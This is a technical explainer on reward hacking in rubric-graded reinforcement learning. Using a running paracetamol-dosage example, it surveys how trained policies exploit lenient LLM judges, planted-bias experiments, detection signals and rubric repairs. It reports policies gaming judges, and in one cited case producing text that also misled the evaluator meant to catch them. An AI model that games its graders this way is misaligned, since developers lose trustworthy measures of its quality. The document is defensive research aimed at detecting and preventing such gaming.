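$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum_j w_j N_j J_j}{\sum_j w_j N_j}$$

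Here *N*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the credit is new, *J*<sub>j</sub> is 1 if the whole panel rejects it, and the sums run over all criteria and prompts. If an answer newly earns five points for the warning and three for a source, and the panel rejects only the credit for the warning, the rate is 5/8, or about 63%.

Under the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong judge, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Larger policies were no less prone to exploiting the weak judge. For policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the medical rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

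The results split the same way on HealthBench, which has physician-written criteria and used a different judge. The model trained with the weak judge peaked at 0.293 after 200 steps and fell to 0.277 by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge reached 0.316.

Some undeserved new credits would appear even if the policy never changed, because its answers vary and every judge makes mistakes. The panel judged that the untrained model met about 29% of the medical criteria by weight. At the error rates in the table, about 16% of the strong judge's credits and 31% of the weak judge's would then be wrong before any training. The steady 15–21% is therefore close to ordinary error, and the evidence of exploitation is the weak judge's climb. Part of that climb may also have occurred because real improvements ran out, leaving false credits as a larger share of the new ones.

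The panel can be wrong too. On a separate set of medical answers graded by experts, its members had macro-F1 scores between 79.7 and 80.9 (the agreement measure used earlier for HealthBench's judge, here out of 100). The strong training judge scored 80.2, within the same range, so the experts might well have sided with it in some of its disputes with the panel. The weak judge scored 76.3.

### How the judges went wrong

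Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 of these rejected credits. GPT-5.4 described in one sentence why the judge had failed in each case, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions. Three errors recurred, illustrated here with the paracetamol warning:

| Error | Share | An answer that might get the five points |
|---|---|---|
| Crediting a criterion with several parts when the answer meets only some | 36.0% | "Cold remedies often contain paracetamol" (doesn't say that it counts toward the total) |
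| Treating unstated content as stated | 34.6% | "Stay under 4,000 mg from all sources" (doesn't mention the cold remedy) |
| Matching the topic loosely | 29.4% | "Check your other medicines" |

The judges' instructions told them to fail a criterion unless the answer met every part of it. Even so, overlooking a missing part was the most common specific error, at 32.9% of all cases. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. Mahmoud and colleagues take this as a sign that the errors come from the difficulty of checking rubrics rather than from one model's blind spots. (The same model described every case, which may have made the two judges look more alike.)

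Loose topical matching resembles the causal form of Goodhart's law, since a policy can mention a topic without addressing it. Giving credit for partly met criteria is closer to the extremal form. In ordinary answers, the parts of a warning tend to appear together, so a judge that checks only one part is usually right. This check fails when a policy has learned to supply only one part of what each criterion requires.

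When a judge treats unstated content as stated, it is guessing from the rest of the answer. Selecting for high scores then favors answers on which it guessed too generously, which is the regressional form of Goodhart's law. Any of these errors can fit more than one form, though. Training can teach the policy to write answers that mislead the judge, whereas best-of-n can only pick answers that happen to do so.

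### A warning signal from the policy itself

Having three frontier models grade every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues propose the self-internalization gap, a signal that needs no outside judge. A policy that has learned a rubric's criteria should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

To measure the gap, they put the rubric into the prompt and have the policy write ten answers. They then compute how probable each answer is for the same policy with the rubric in the prompt and without it:

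$$\Delta = \mathrm{mean}\big[\log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \log p(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averaged over tokens (words or parts of words). The gap is normally negative, and it approaches zero as the policy comes to write without the rubric what it would write with it. A gap of −0.2 means a typical token is about 18% less likely without the rubric.

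In all four runs, the gap correlated with the panel's score at between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak judge, the gap narrowed until the middle of training and then stalled or widened, while the judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. Answer length doesn't explain this, because answers lengthened more under the weak judge, where the gap stopped narrowing.

A developer can use the signal to decide when to stop training, though the gains were modest. In medical runs with three sizes of policy, the checkpoint with the narrowest gap scored at most 0.13 points out of 100 below the best checkpoint, as measured by the panel. The checkpoint that the training judge scored highest was between 0.45 and 1.81 points below the best.

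The gap also can't show what a rubric leaves out, because it is measured against the answers the policy writes when given the rubric. Under the strong judge, the gap kept narrowing until the end of training, even though judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model.

### Planting a known bias

Nobody knows in advance which mistakes a judge will make, so it is hard to study how a policy finds them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias themselves. In their test environment, CHERRL, the reward is an ordinary rubric score plus a 0.5 bonus when a second judge detects a chosen feature. They used four features: certain words, a warm closing phrase, praise of the answer itself, and a rigid three-part format.

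They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on HealthBench and on VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks. Hacking began in six of the eight runs. They marked its start as the step when the bonus and the feature's frequency among top-scoring answers had both passed set thresholds.

The odds ratio in the table is the odds of finding the feature in a successful answer divided by the odds of finding it in an unsuccessful one, measured over the first 60 steps. A ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in successful answers.

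| Feature | Task | Odds ratio | Onset (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-praise | VerInstruct | 0.53 | 478 |
| Self-praise | HealthBench | 0.57 | 460 |
| Three-part format | VerInstruct | 0.86 | 301 |
| Certain words | HealthBench | 0.91 | 91 |
| Warm closing phrase | HealthBench | 1.02 | 68 |
| Certain words | VerInstruct | 1.09 | 116 |

Policies tended to find features with a higher odds ratio sooner, presumably because training reinforces whatever appears in successful answers. Six runs are few, but the pattern suggests that the better an indicator is, the sooner a policy will exploit a judge that over-rewards it. In the earlier batch where 80% of good answers and 30% of bad ones cited a source, the odds ratio for citing a source is 9.3. If the pattern extends that far, a policy would discover very early that a judge over-rewards citations.

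The model that learned self-praise on HealthBench ended with a score of 36.1, down from 42.8 before training. Training without a planted bias raised the score to 47.4. But the bonus was large and was added to the whole score, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about misreadings of a single criterion.

Which of the judge's errors a policy exploits also depends on how often the policy already writes the pattern that the judge wrongly accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply that frequency by the judge's rate of wrongly accepting the pattern. They tested this product as a predictor on mathematics problems, after fine-tuning the policy to make certain worthless patterns more common. In all 12 of the main runs where exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest product. In only six of them was it also the pattern the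 judge wrongly accepted most often.

By this reasoning, a developer should worry more about "check your other medicines" than about an odd phrase that the judge always credits. If "check your other medicines" appears in 20% of answers and the judge credits it half the time, it earns undeserved points in one answer in ten. That makes it a hundred times more likely to be reinforced than an odd phrase that appears in one answer in 1,000.

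The results of these experiments fit the causal and extremal forms of Goodhart's law. None of them requires the adversarial form, in which a policy sets out to deceive the judge. When Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B to praise its own answers, it did so in 95% of attempts, yet in training it took more than 450 steps to exploit a judge that rewarded self-praise. This looks more like a reward gradually reinforcing accidental self-praise than like a plan. Evidence of the adversarial form would have to show that a policy had aims of its own.

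### Removing criteria at random

A policy can rely on a judge's mistake only if the same criterion earns points step after step. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) therefore removes a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. The judge grades all answers to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would compare scores from different rubrics.

GPT-4o-mini judged the Qwen3 models' answers during training. Every 20 steps, Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much, also graded their answers to questions from outside the training set. Without dropout, the 8-billion-parameter medical model's score from the stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from the training judge rose to 72%. Almost all of the training judge's errors were too lenient. At step 600, it gave credit on 41.5% of the criteria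 where the stronger judge gave none, and denied credit on only 2.5% where the stronger judge gave it.

For the 8-billion-parameter models, dropout had these effects. All rows except those for the best score are averages over steps 400 to 600:

| | No dropout | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| **HealthBench Hard** | | | |
| Stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
| Criteria wrongly credited | 40.4 | 38.9 | 37.2 |
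| Best score at any step | 31.2 | 30.9 | 31.5 |
| **ResearchQA** | | | |
| Stronger judge's score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Criteria wrongly credited | 37.3 | 29.8 | 29.5 |
| Best score at any step | 67.5 | 69.4 | 69.8 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. On both tests, the model without dropout did better at its peak than the models with dropout did late in training, so a developer who could use the stronger judge would gain more from stopping early than from dropout.

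The medical gains may also be partly luck. Most settings had a single run, but Yang and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with 50% dropout twice. One run averaged 26.2 and the other 23.1, about the same as the 23.2 without dropout. The seven-point gain on ResearchQA is harder to attribute to luck.

Rubrics often contain two criteria for the same thing, and one can keep rewarding a shortcut when the other is removed. If each is removed independently with a 50% chance, both are removed only 25% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout, which removes similar criteria together, raised the stronger judge's score by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points, though most of these results also come from single runs.

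Dropout doesn't distinguish constitutive criteria from indicators. To see what this means, let *δ*<sub>j</sub> be how far an answer's verdict on criterion *j* lies above the group's average. With the full rubric, the answer's lead in points is the sum of *w*<sub>j</sub>*δ*<sub>j</sub>. If each criterion disappears with probability *f*, the average lead shrinks by the factor 1 − *f*, which GRPO's scaling cancels, and its variance is

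$$f(1-f)\sum_j w_j^2\,\delta_j^2$$

When *f* is 0.5, an answer that leads by five points because of the warning alone has a variance of 6.25, while one that leads by five points because of five one-point items has a variance of 1.25. The noise makes it harder to learn a shortcut that depends on one heavy criterion, but it also makes the warning harder to learn. Yang and colleagues offer this argument as motivation, not as an established mechanism, and mention exempting certain criteria from being dropped as a possible extension.

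### Better judges

The simplest remedy is a more accurate judge, and there is good evidence that it helps. The exploitation rate climbed only under the weak judge. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that the more accurate a judge was, the less deeply policies fooled it, with a correlation of −0.69 over 12 pairings of judge and policy. Its evidence on how soon hacking starts was inconclusive.

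The best judges are also about as accurate as people on clear criteria. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 2,458 human-labeled cases, each with one criterion. They measured balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on met and unmet criteria. On research reports, the best model scored 94.7% and the human annotators averaged 94.5%. On much longer records of coding agents at work, the figures were 89.4% and 90.5%. The researchers had removed ambiguous criteria, so judges would probably do worse on an ordinary rubric.

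A judge with higher average accuracy can still be easier to exploit. Lyu and colleagues compared two judges with accuracies of 0.979 and 0.933 on hard prompts, and policies exploited the more accurate one in all three runs and the other in only one. The more accurate judge graded ordinary answers better but was more likely to accept patterns that the policies happened to produce.

Taking several votes from the same judge helps with random errors but can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time. In tests by Peng and colleagues, most of the gain came from the first three to five votes. A panel of different judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared language models with Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities and writes no explanations. On the cases where Jev was most confidently wrong,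 96% of the language models' verdicts matched its answer, whereas independent errors would have produced about 50%. More expensive models from the same companies made the same errors.

Peng and colleagues found that three frontier models shared 16% of their errors on research reports. This seems to contradict the overlap that Rao and Callison-Burch found, but independent judges with the same error rates would share only about 4%, if the figure means errors in common as a share of all errors that either judge made. A panel therefore catches many mistakes but misses more than its size suggests. The human labels may explain part of the overlap in Rao and Callison-Burch's study, because most of their criteria used graded scales on which raters may have followed unwritten conventions.

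A policy may also learn to fool the evaluator meant to catch it. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of such errors, cites an experiment that trained policies with judges that reason before answering. The policies produced text that also misled the stronger judge used for evaluation, and they won 89.6% of comparisons on a creative-writing test.

A judge that never misread a criterion would still apply only its text. Suppose the paracetamol criterion said "warns about other products that contain paracetamol, such as cold remedies". Under the usual instructions, an answer doesn't have to include every example after "such as", so a perfect judge would have to credit a warning that mentioned only sleeping tablets. The person with the cold remedy might not realize that the warning applied to them. And as *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) points out, an evaluator can't apply a criterion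 that its rubric doesn't contain.

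## Sorting criteria and rewriting indicators

A more accurate judge would still give three points for "according to the NHS", because the criterion only requires the answer to name a source. To fix this, a developer has to revise the rubric, preferably before a policy learns to rely on its weak points. The developer first has to identify which criteria are indicators. Editing answers one feature at a time gives the clearest result, but it is slow for a collection as large as HealthBench, and a vote among experts is quicker.

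### Asking experts what is essential

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* borrows a measure that C. H. Lawshe proposed in 1975, the content validity ratio. Each of *N* experts says whether a criterion is essential to the task. If *n*<sub>i</sub> of them say that criterion *i* is, its ratio is

$$\mathrm{CVR}_i = \frac{n_i - N/2}{N/2}$$

The ratio is 1 if every expert calls the criterion essential, 0 if exactly half do, and −1 if none does. Suppose five experts vote on the paracetamol rubric, with correct spelling added as a seventh item:

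| Criterion | Votes for "essential" | Ratio | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum | 5 | 1.0 | Constitutive |
| Warning about the cold remedy | 5 | 1.0 | Constitutive |
| Named source | 3 | 0.2 | Indicator |
| Asking a pharmacist | 3 | 0.2 | Contributory |
| Limitations | 2 | −0.2 | Indicator at most |
| Correct spelling of the drug's name | 1 | −0.6 | Constitutive |
| Clear headings | 0 | −1.0 | Contributory |

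These imaginary votes identify the two items that keep the person safe. But "essential" refers to importance, so correct spelling scores low even though it is constitutive. The named source gets a majority because some professionals expect references in everything they read. The ratio also can't reveal a missing criterion, since experts vote only on the criteria listed.

The developer would sort the items better by telling the experts who is asking and having them vote on whether a perfect answer would be worse without each item (the removal test). The formula would stay the same, but the named source would probably lose its votes and spelling would gain some.

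### Planting defects in good rubrics

The guide tested whether such votes can detect bad criteria, using 720 damaged copies of the 60 expert rubrics whose weights it had checked. Each copy had one kind of defect in about a quarter, half or three-quarters of its criteria.

One of the defects was hackability, meaning that an answer could easily earn top marks by adding length, citations or keywords without doing the task any better. To plant this defect, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.6 replace what a criterion required with a surface feature, such as a heading or a minimum length, in effect turning constitutive criteria into indicators.

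Replacing half of the criteria lowered the average ratio by 0.70, which was 2.83 times the standard deviation of the changes across rubrics (*d* = −2.83). If the votes on the untouched criteria stayed the same, each replaced criterion lost between three and four of its five votes. A randomly picked hackable copy had a higher ratio than a randomly picked original only 13% of the time.

However, the experts were simulated, as in the guide's check of the weights. GPT-5.5 wrote five one-line profiles for each task, such as an interventional cardiologist and a documentation auditor, and then voted as each of them, so the five votes were not independent. A panel of three other models produced a similar effect (−2.51), so the result isn't specific to GPT-5.5, but human experts may care more about references and headings. The planted indicators were probably also cruder than the ones people write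 by accident.

A low ratio doesn't show which defect a rubric has either. Needlessly strict wording (−2.04) and criteria that graded the wrong thing (−1.85) lowered it almost as much. The researchers therefore trained a simple classifier on 17 measures, including the ratio and the number of criteria. It identified the planted defect correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 56.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 working directly from the task and the rubric.

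The classifier had an advantage in this comparison because it received the change in each measure from the undamaged original. Claude had no original to compare against, and a developer with a new rubric won't have one either. Claude recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound, so a developer who asks a model to find faults in a rubric should expect false alarms.

### Four repairs

The most direct way to fix an indicator is to replace it with the property it signals. "Cites a source" becomes "the cited source supports every dosage claim". This addresses the causal form of Goodhart's law, because typing "NHS" next to a wrong dose no longer raises the score. But the judge has to do much more work. If an answer makes four dosage claims and cites two pages, the judge must open both pages and check each claim against them, and it may not be able to open them at all. The framework by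 Rao and Callison-Burch has a "cannot assess" verdict for such cases, and the developer decides whether the item then fails, gets partial credit or is left out of the score.

The new wording is also unclear about answers that cite nothing. One judge might pass such an answer because no source contradicts it, while another might fail it even though the dose is right. For the person with back pain, "every dosage claim agrees with NHS advice" is better because it doesn't require a citation. For the hospital pharmacist who needs a reference for a leaflet, the rubric should require both agreement with NHS advice and a citation.

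A criterion that rewards a generic caveat needs to become specific. For example, "Mentions limitations" could become "says that adults under 50 kg may need a lower maximum". A stock disclaimer then gets no points, which again addresses the causal form. This change also removes a shortcut that works on many prompts. Yang and colleagues, who tested rubric dropout, point out that generic criteria such as "well-organized" recur across training prompts, so a policy can collect points on all of those prompts by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary.

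Specific caveats take little extra judging effort, but they are rigid. An answer that mentions liver disease instead of low body weight would get no points. Widening the criterion to "names a group for whom 4,000 mg may be too much" would accept both, but then the policy could learn to mention a group that fits almost any drug. Someone who knows the subject also has to write a new caveat for every prompt.

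Absence-based criteria, such as "contains no wrong dose", address the extremal form. When a policy is rewarded only for adding material, every extra claim may gain points. With an absence-based criterion, an extra claim may also lose points. Rubric writers cannot list every fault in advance, but they can add criteria as faults appear. Mahmoud and colleagues describe earlier work in which models wrote long evaluations of their own answers to fool the judge, and the researchers added criteria against this.

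Checking that an answer lacks something takes more work than checking that it includes something. To find a warning, a judge needs to locate one sentence, but to rule out a wrong dose it has to check every dose. Each check is also another chance to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly objects to 1% of correct claims will fail 10% of faultless answers with 10 claims and 26% of those with 30. The *Hitchhikers Guide* adds that a requirement like "all facts are true" is unusable unless the rubric limits what the judge must check and names the source to check it against.

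The last repair leaves the indicator unchanged but removes it from the reward. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, imagines a teacher who notices that students who ask questions learn more, and so makes the number of questions part of the grade. Students then ask questions that get in the way of learning. The teacher could have kept counting questions without basing grades on the count, which would have remained a useful sign of learning.

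A developer can do the same with citations. If they earn nothing in training, the policy has no direct incentive to fake them, so this too addresses the causal form. It costs nothing during training and one easy check per answer in an evaluation. If citations become much more common anyway, the policy may be looking things up more often, or the judge may be rewarding citations under some other criterion. Reading a few dozen answers should show which. The developer does give up whatever push the points gave the policy toward using sources. (Secrecy has another cost with people, which Manheim notes: a hidden metric can seem unfair.)

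None of these repairs eliminates the regressional form, but the first three reduce it if the judge applies the new criteria about as reliably as the old ones.

### Rewording criteria during training

Two methods from October 2026 automate parts of this work. The first, *MetaRubric*, starts from a problem it calls vacuous credit, where a judge gives points for something that is entirely missing from the answer. In the paper's example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether this varies by region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only says that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge marks the criterion as met.

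To see how common this is, they took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion during training and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that met it, leaving general remarks in place. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%.

MetaRubric makes credit harder to get. For each criterion, the judge scores from 0 to 1 whether the answer meets the requirement, whether it contains the required information or action, and whether the evidence supports it. The credit is the lowest of the three scores. "Check your other medicines" might get 0.6, 0.1 and 0.5 on the paracetamol warning, which would earn 0.5 of the five points. The judge also rates how well the evidence supports the whole answer, and the rubric score can't exceed that rating and is lowered further by padding.

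The method then pairs each training prompt with a copy in which one fact is different, and gives the copy its own rubric. In a copy of the paracetamol question, the person might be taking no other medicine, so a policy that warns about the cold remedy in every answer would earn nothing for the warning half the time. A small model also tries to answer multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, which adds a reward for facts that a reader can recover.

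After each stage of training, MetaRubric adjusts the weights and wording of the rubric's criteria. Groups of criteria that the policy fails unusually often gain up to a fifth in weight, and the others lose some. A language model proposes clearer wording, such as "asks for the patient's location" instead of "considers the patient's location". The new wording is accepted only if it brings the judge closer to a reference panel on held-out answers and a reviewer model confirms that the requirement is still the same.

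The researchers tested the method on PubMedQA, which has 500 yes-no-maybe questions about biomedical abstracts. No rubric is involved in scoring them:

| Model | Ordinary GRPO | Best other training method | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

The gains over ordinary GRPO are large, at 6.0 to 20.4 percentage points, but the lead over the best alternative is small, and for Qwen3-8B it is one question. Each configuration ran once.

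Better wording alone doesn't explain MetaRubric's gains. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 8.8 before training, 10.6 after ordinary GRPO and 13.0 with MetaRubric. When the researchers restarted training with MetaRubric's final rubric, the model scored only 9.0. They suggest that changes to the rubric help because they match the errors the model is making at the time.

MetaRubric is also designed to keep each requirement the same, so it wouldn't turn "cites a named source" into a criterion about doses. It makes the judge apply the criteria more strictly, but someone still has to choose the right ones.

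### Attacking a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, look for a rubric's weak points before any training. Manheim recommends much the same for metrics in general under the name "pre-gaming", which means imagining how people could exploit a metric before adopting it. The method, RubricArmor, has language models do both the exploiting and the repairs:

1. A model writes a first rubric from the question.
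2. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion and still fail the person who asked, and it names the flaw.
3. The judge checks that the answer really gets full marks. A second judge, which doesn't see the rubric, checks that the flaw is present and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the flaw. Each criterion must check one thing, state the facts needed to judge it, and not overlap with the others.
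5. The judge grades the flawed answer again. If it now loses points and a reviewer approves the change, the new rubric replaces the old one.

The process repeats for up to seven rounds and stops early after three consecutive rounds without an accepted change. An attacker could exploit the paracetamol rubric by writing an answer that meets all six criteria and then says that going over the limit for a few days is fine if the pain is bad. The repair might be to add a criterion that the answer must not describe more than 4,000 mg a day as safe.

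The researchers tested the rubrics on nine sets of answer pairs in which one answer was known to be better. RubricArmor's rubrics scored the better answer higher 77.1% of the time, counting ties as half. The figure was 70.1% for the initial rubrics and 74.0% for the method from *Chasing the Tail*, which refines rubrics by comparing strong answers. The rubrics hardly grew (from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on one benchmark), so the improvement didn't come from adding many criteria.

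The attacks need to be real answers with real flaws. Accuracy was 71.7% when the attacker only described possible flaws without writing an answer, and 72.8% when it wrote answers that passed but weren't deliberately flawed.

Better rubrics also led to better policies. The researchers trained three small models on 2,000 questions from real users, and RubricArmor gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons. On HealthBench Hard, training with rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* slightly lowered communication quality for all three models, while training with RubricArmor raised it.

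The search looks only for bad answers that pass, so it would never find a safe three-sentence answer that loses points for having no headings. However, the repair and reviewer models are instructed to allow other correct solutions. Yang and colleagues also note that the method needs many model calls for every question and that mistakes by the second judge can end up in the rubric.

### When an indicator is worth keeping

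Manheim counts low cost, quick feedback and simplicity among the things people want from a metric, and an indicator such as a check for a citation has all three. It can also reduce the number of answers that need checking by hand. In the batch where 50 of 100 answers were good, a developer who checks doses by hand would need about two checks on average to find a good answer. If the developer starts with the 55 answers that cite a source, of which 40 are good, the average is about 1.4.

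For some questions, an indicator is all anyone can check. Suppose a doctor asks about combining two new drugs and the rubric writer doesn't know the correct answer. A judge can check whether the AI's answer names the trials it relies on, but not whether its advice is right.

Indicators are also safe for light selection, such as picking the best of eight answers, but not for training over hundreds of steps. A developer can therefore use one rubric to choose among answers and a stricter one for training.

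### The paracetamol rubric, rewritten

Here is a version of the rubric for training. The last two criteria describe faults, so an answer loses points for meeting them:

| Old criterion | New criterion | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct maximum (5) | Gives 4,000 mg, or eight 500 mg tablets, as the most an adult should take in 24 hours | 5 |
| Warning about the cold remedy (5) | Says either not to take paracetamol with a cold remedy that contains it, or to count the remedy toward the maximum | 5 |
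| Asking a pharmacist (2) | Gives a way to find out whether the remedy contains paracetamol | 2 |
| Clear headings (2) | Puts the correct maximum and the advice about the remedy in the first 100 words | 2 |
| Limitations (3) | Says that adults under 50 kg may need a lower maximum | 1 |
| Named source (3) | Gives dosage advice that conflicts with the NHS page | −5 |
| (none) | Repeats itself or adds material unrelated to taking paracetamol safely | −2 |

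The second item corrects a fault in the old rubric, which required the answer to say that the remedy counts toward the total. The NHS advises against combining the two at all, so an answer that followed its advice could have lost five points.

The two contributory items now describe the goals behind them. Asking a pharmacist and reading the label are both ways to find out what the remedy contains, so suggesting either earns the points. Headings were meant to help the person find the important advice, and an answer without headings can do this by putting that advice first.

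The citation no longer earns anything. The developer can still record how often answers name a source and check a sample of the pages.

Under the old rubric, a long answer that never mentioned the cold remedy scored 0.75, while a short one with only the maximum and the warning scored 0.50. Under the new rubric, the long answer gets 5 of 15 points, or 0.33, and the short one gets 12, or 0.80, if it fits into 100 words. The new rubric doesn't need a gate, because an answer that leaves out the remedy also misses most of the smaller items.

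The judge now needs seven requests per answer instead of six, or 112 instead of 96 for a group of 16 answers. Its instructions must also include the NHS page, and it has to compare every dose with that page. Rao and Callison-Burch found that a judge costing five to six times less than another ranked three research systems in the same order, so using a cheaper judge might offset the extra expense. But ranking three finished systems is much easier for a judge than resisting exploitation by a policy trained against it.

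The new rubric is also more rigid than the old one, because it fits this question and few others. If the person weighed 45 kg, the lower maximum should be worth far more than one point. The limit of 100 words is arbitrary, and an answer that sensibly began by asking how much the person had already taken might fail to meet it.

The weights are also debatable. A rambling 900-word answer that puts the vital advice first and covers everything else would get 13 points, one more than the short answer. If the penalty for padding were four points instead of two, the short answer would score higher. Which is better depends on whether this person would read 900 words to learn how to check a label.
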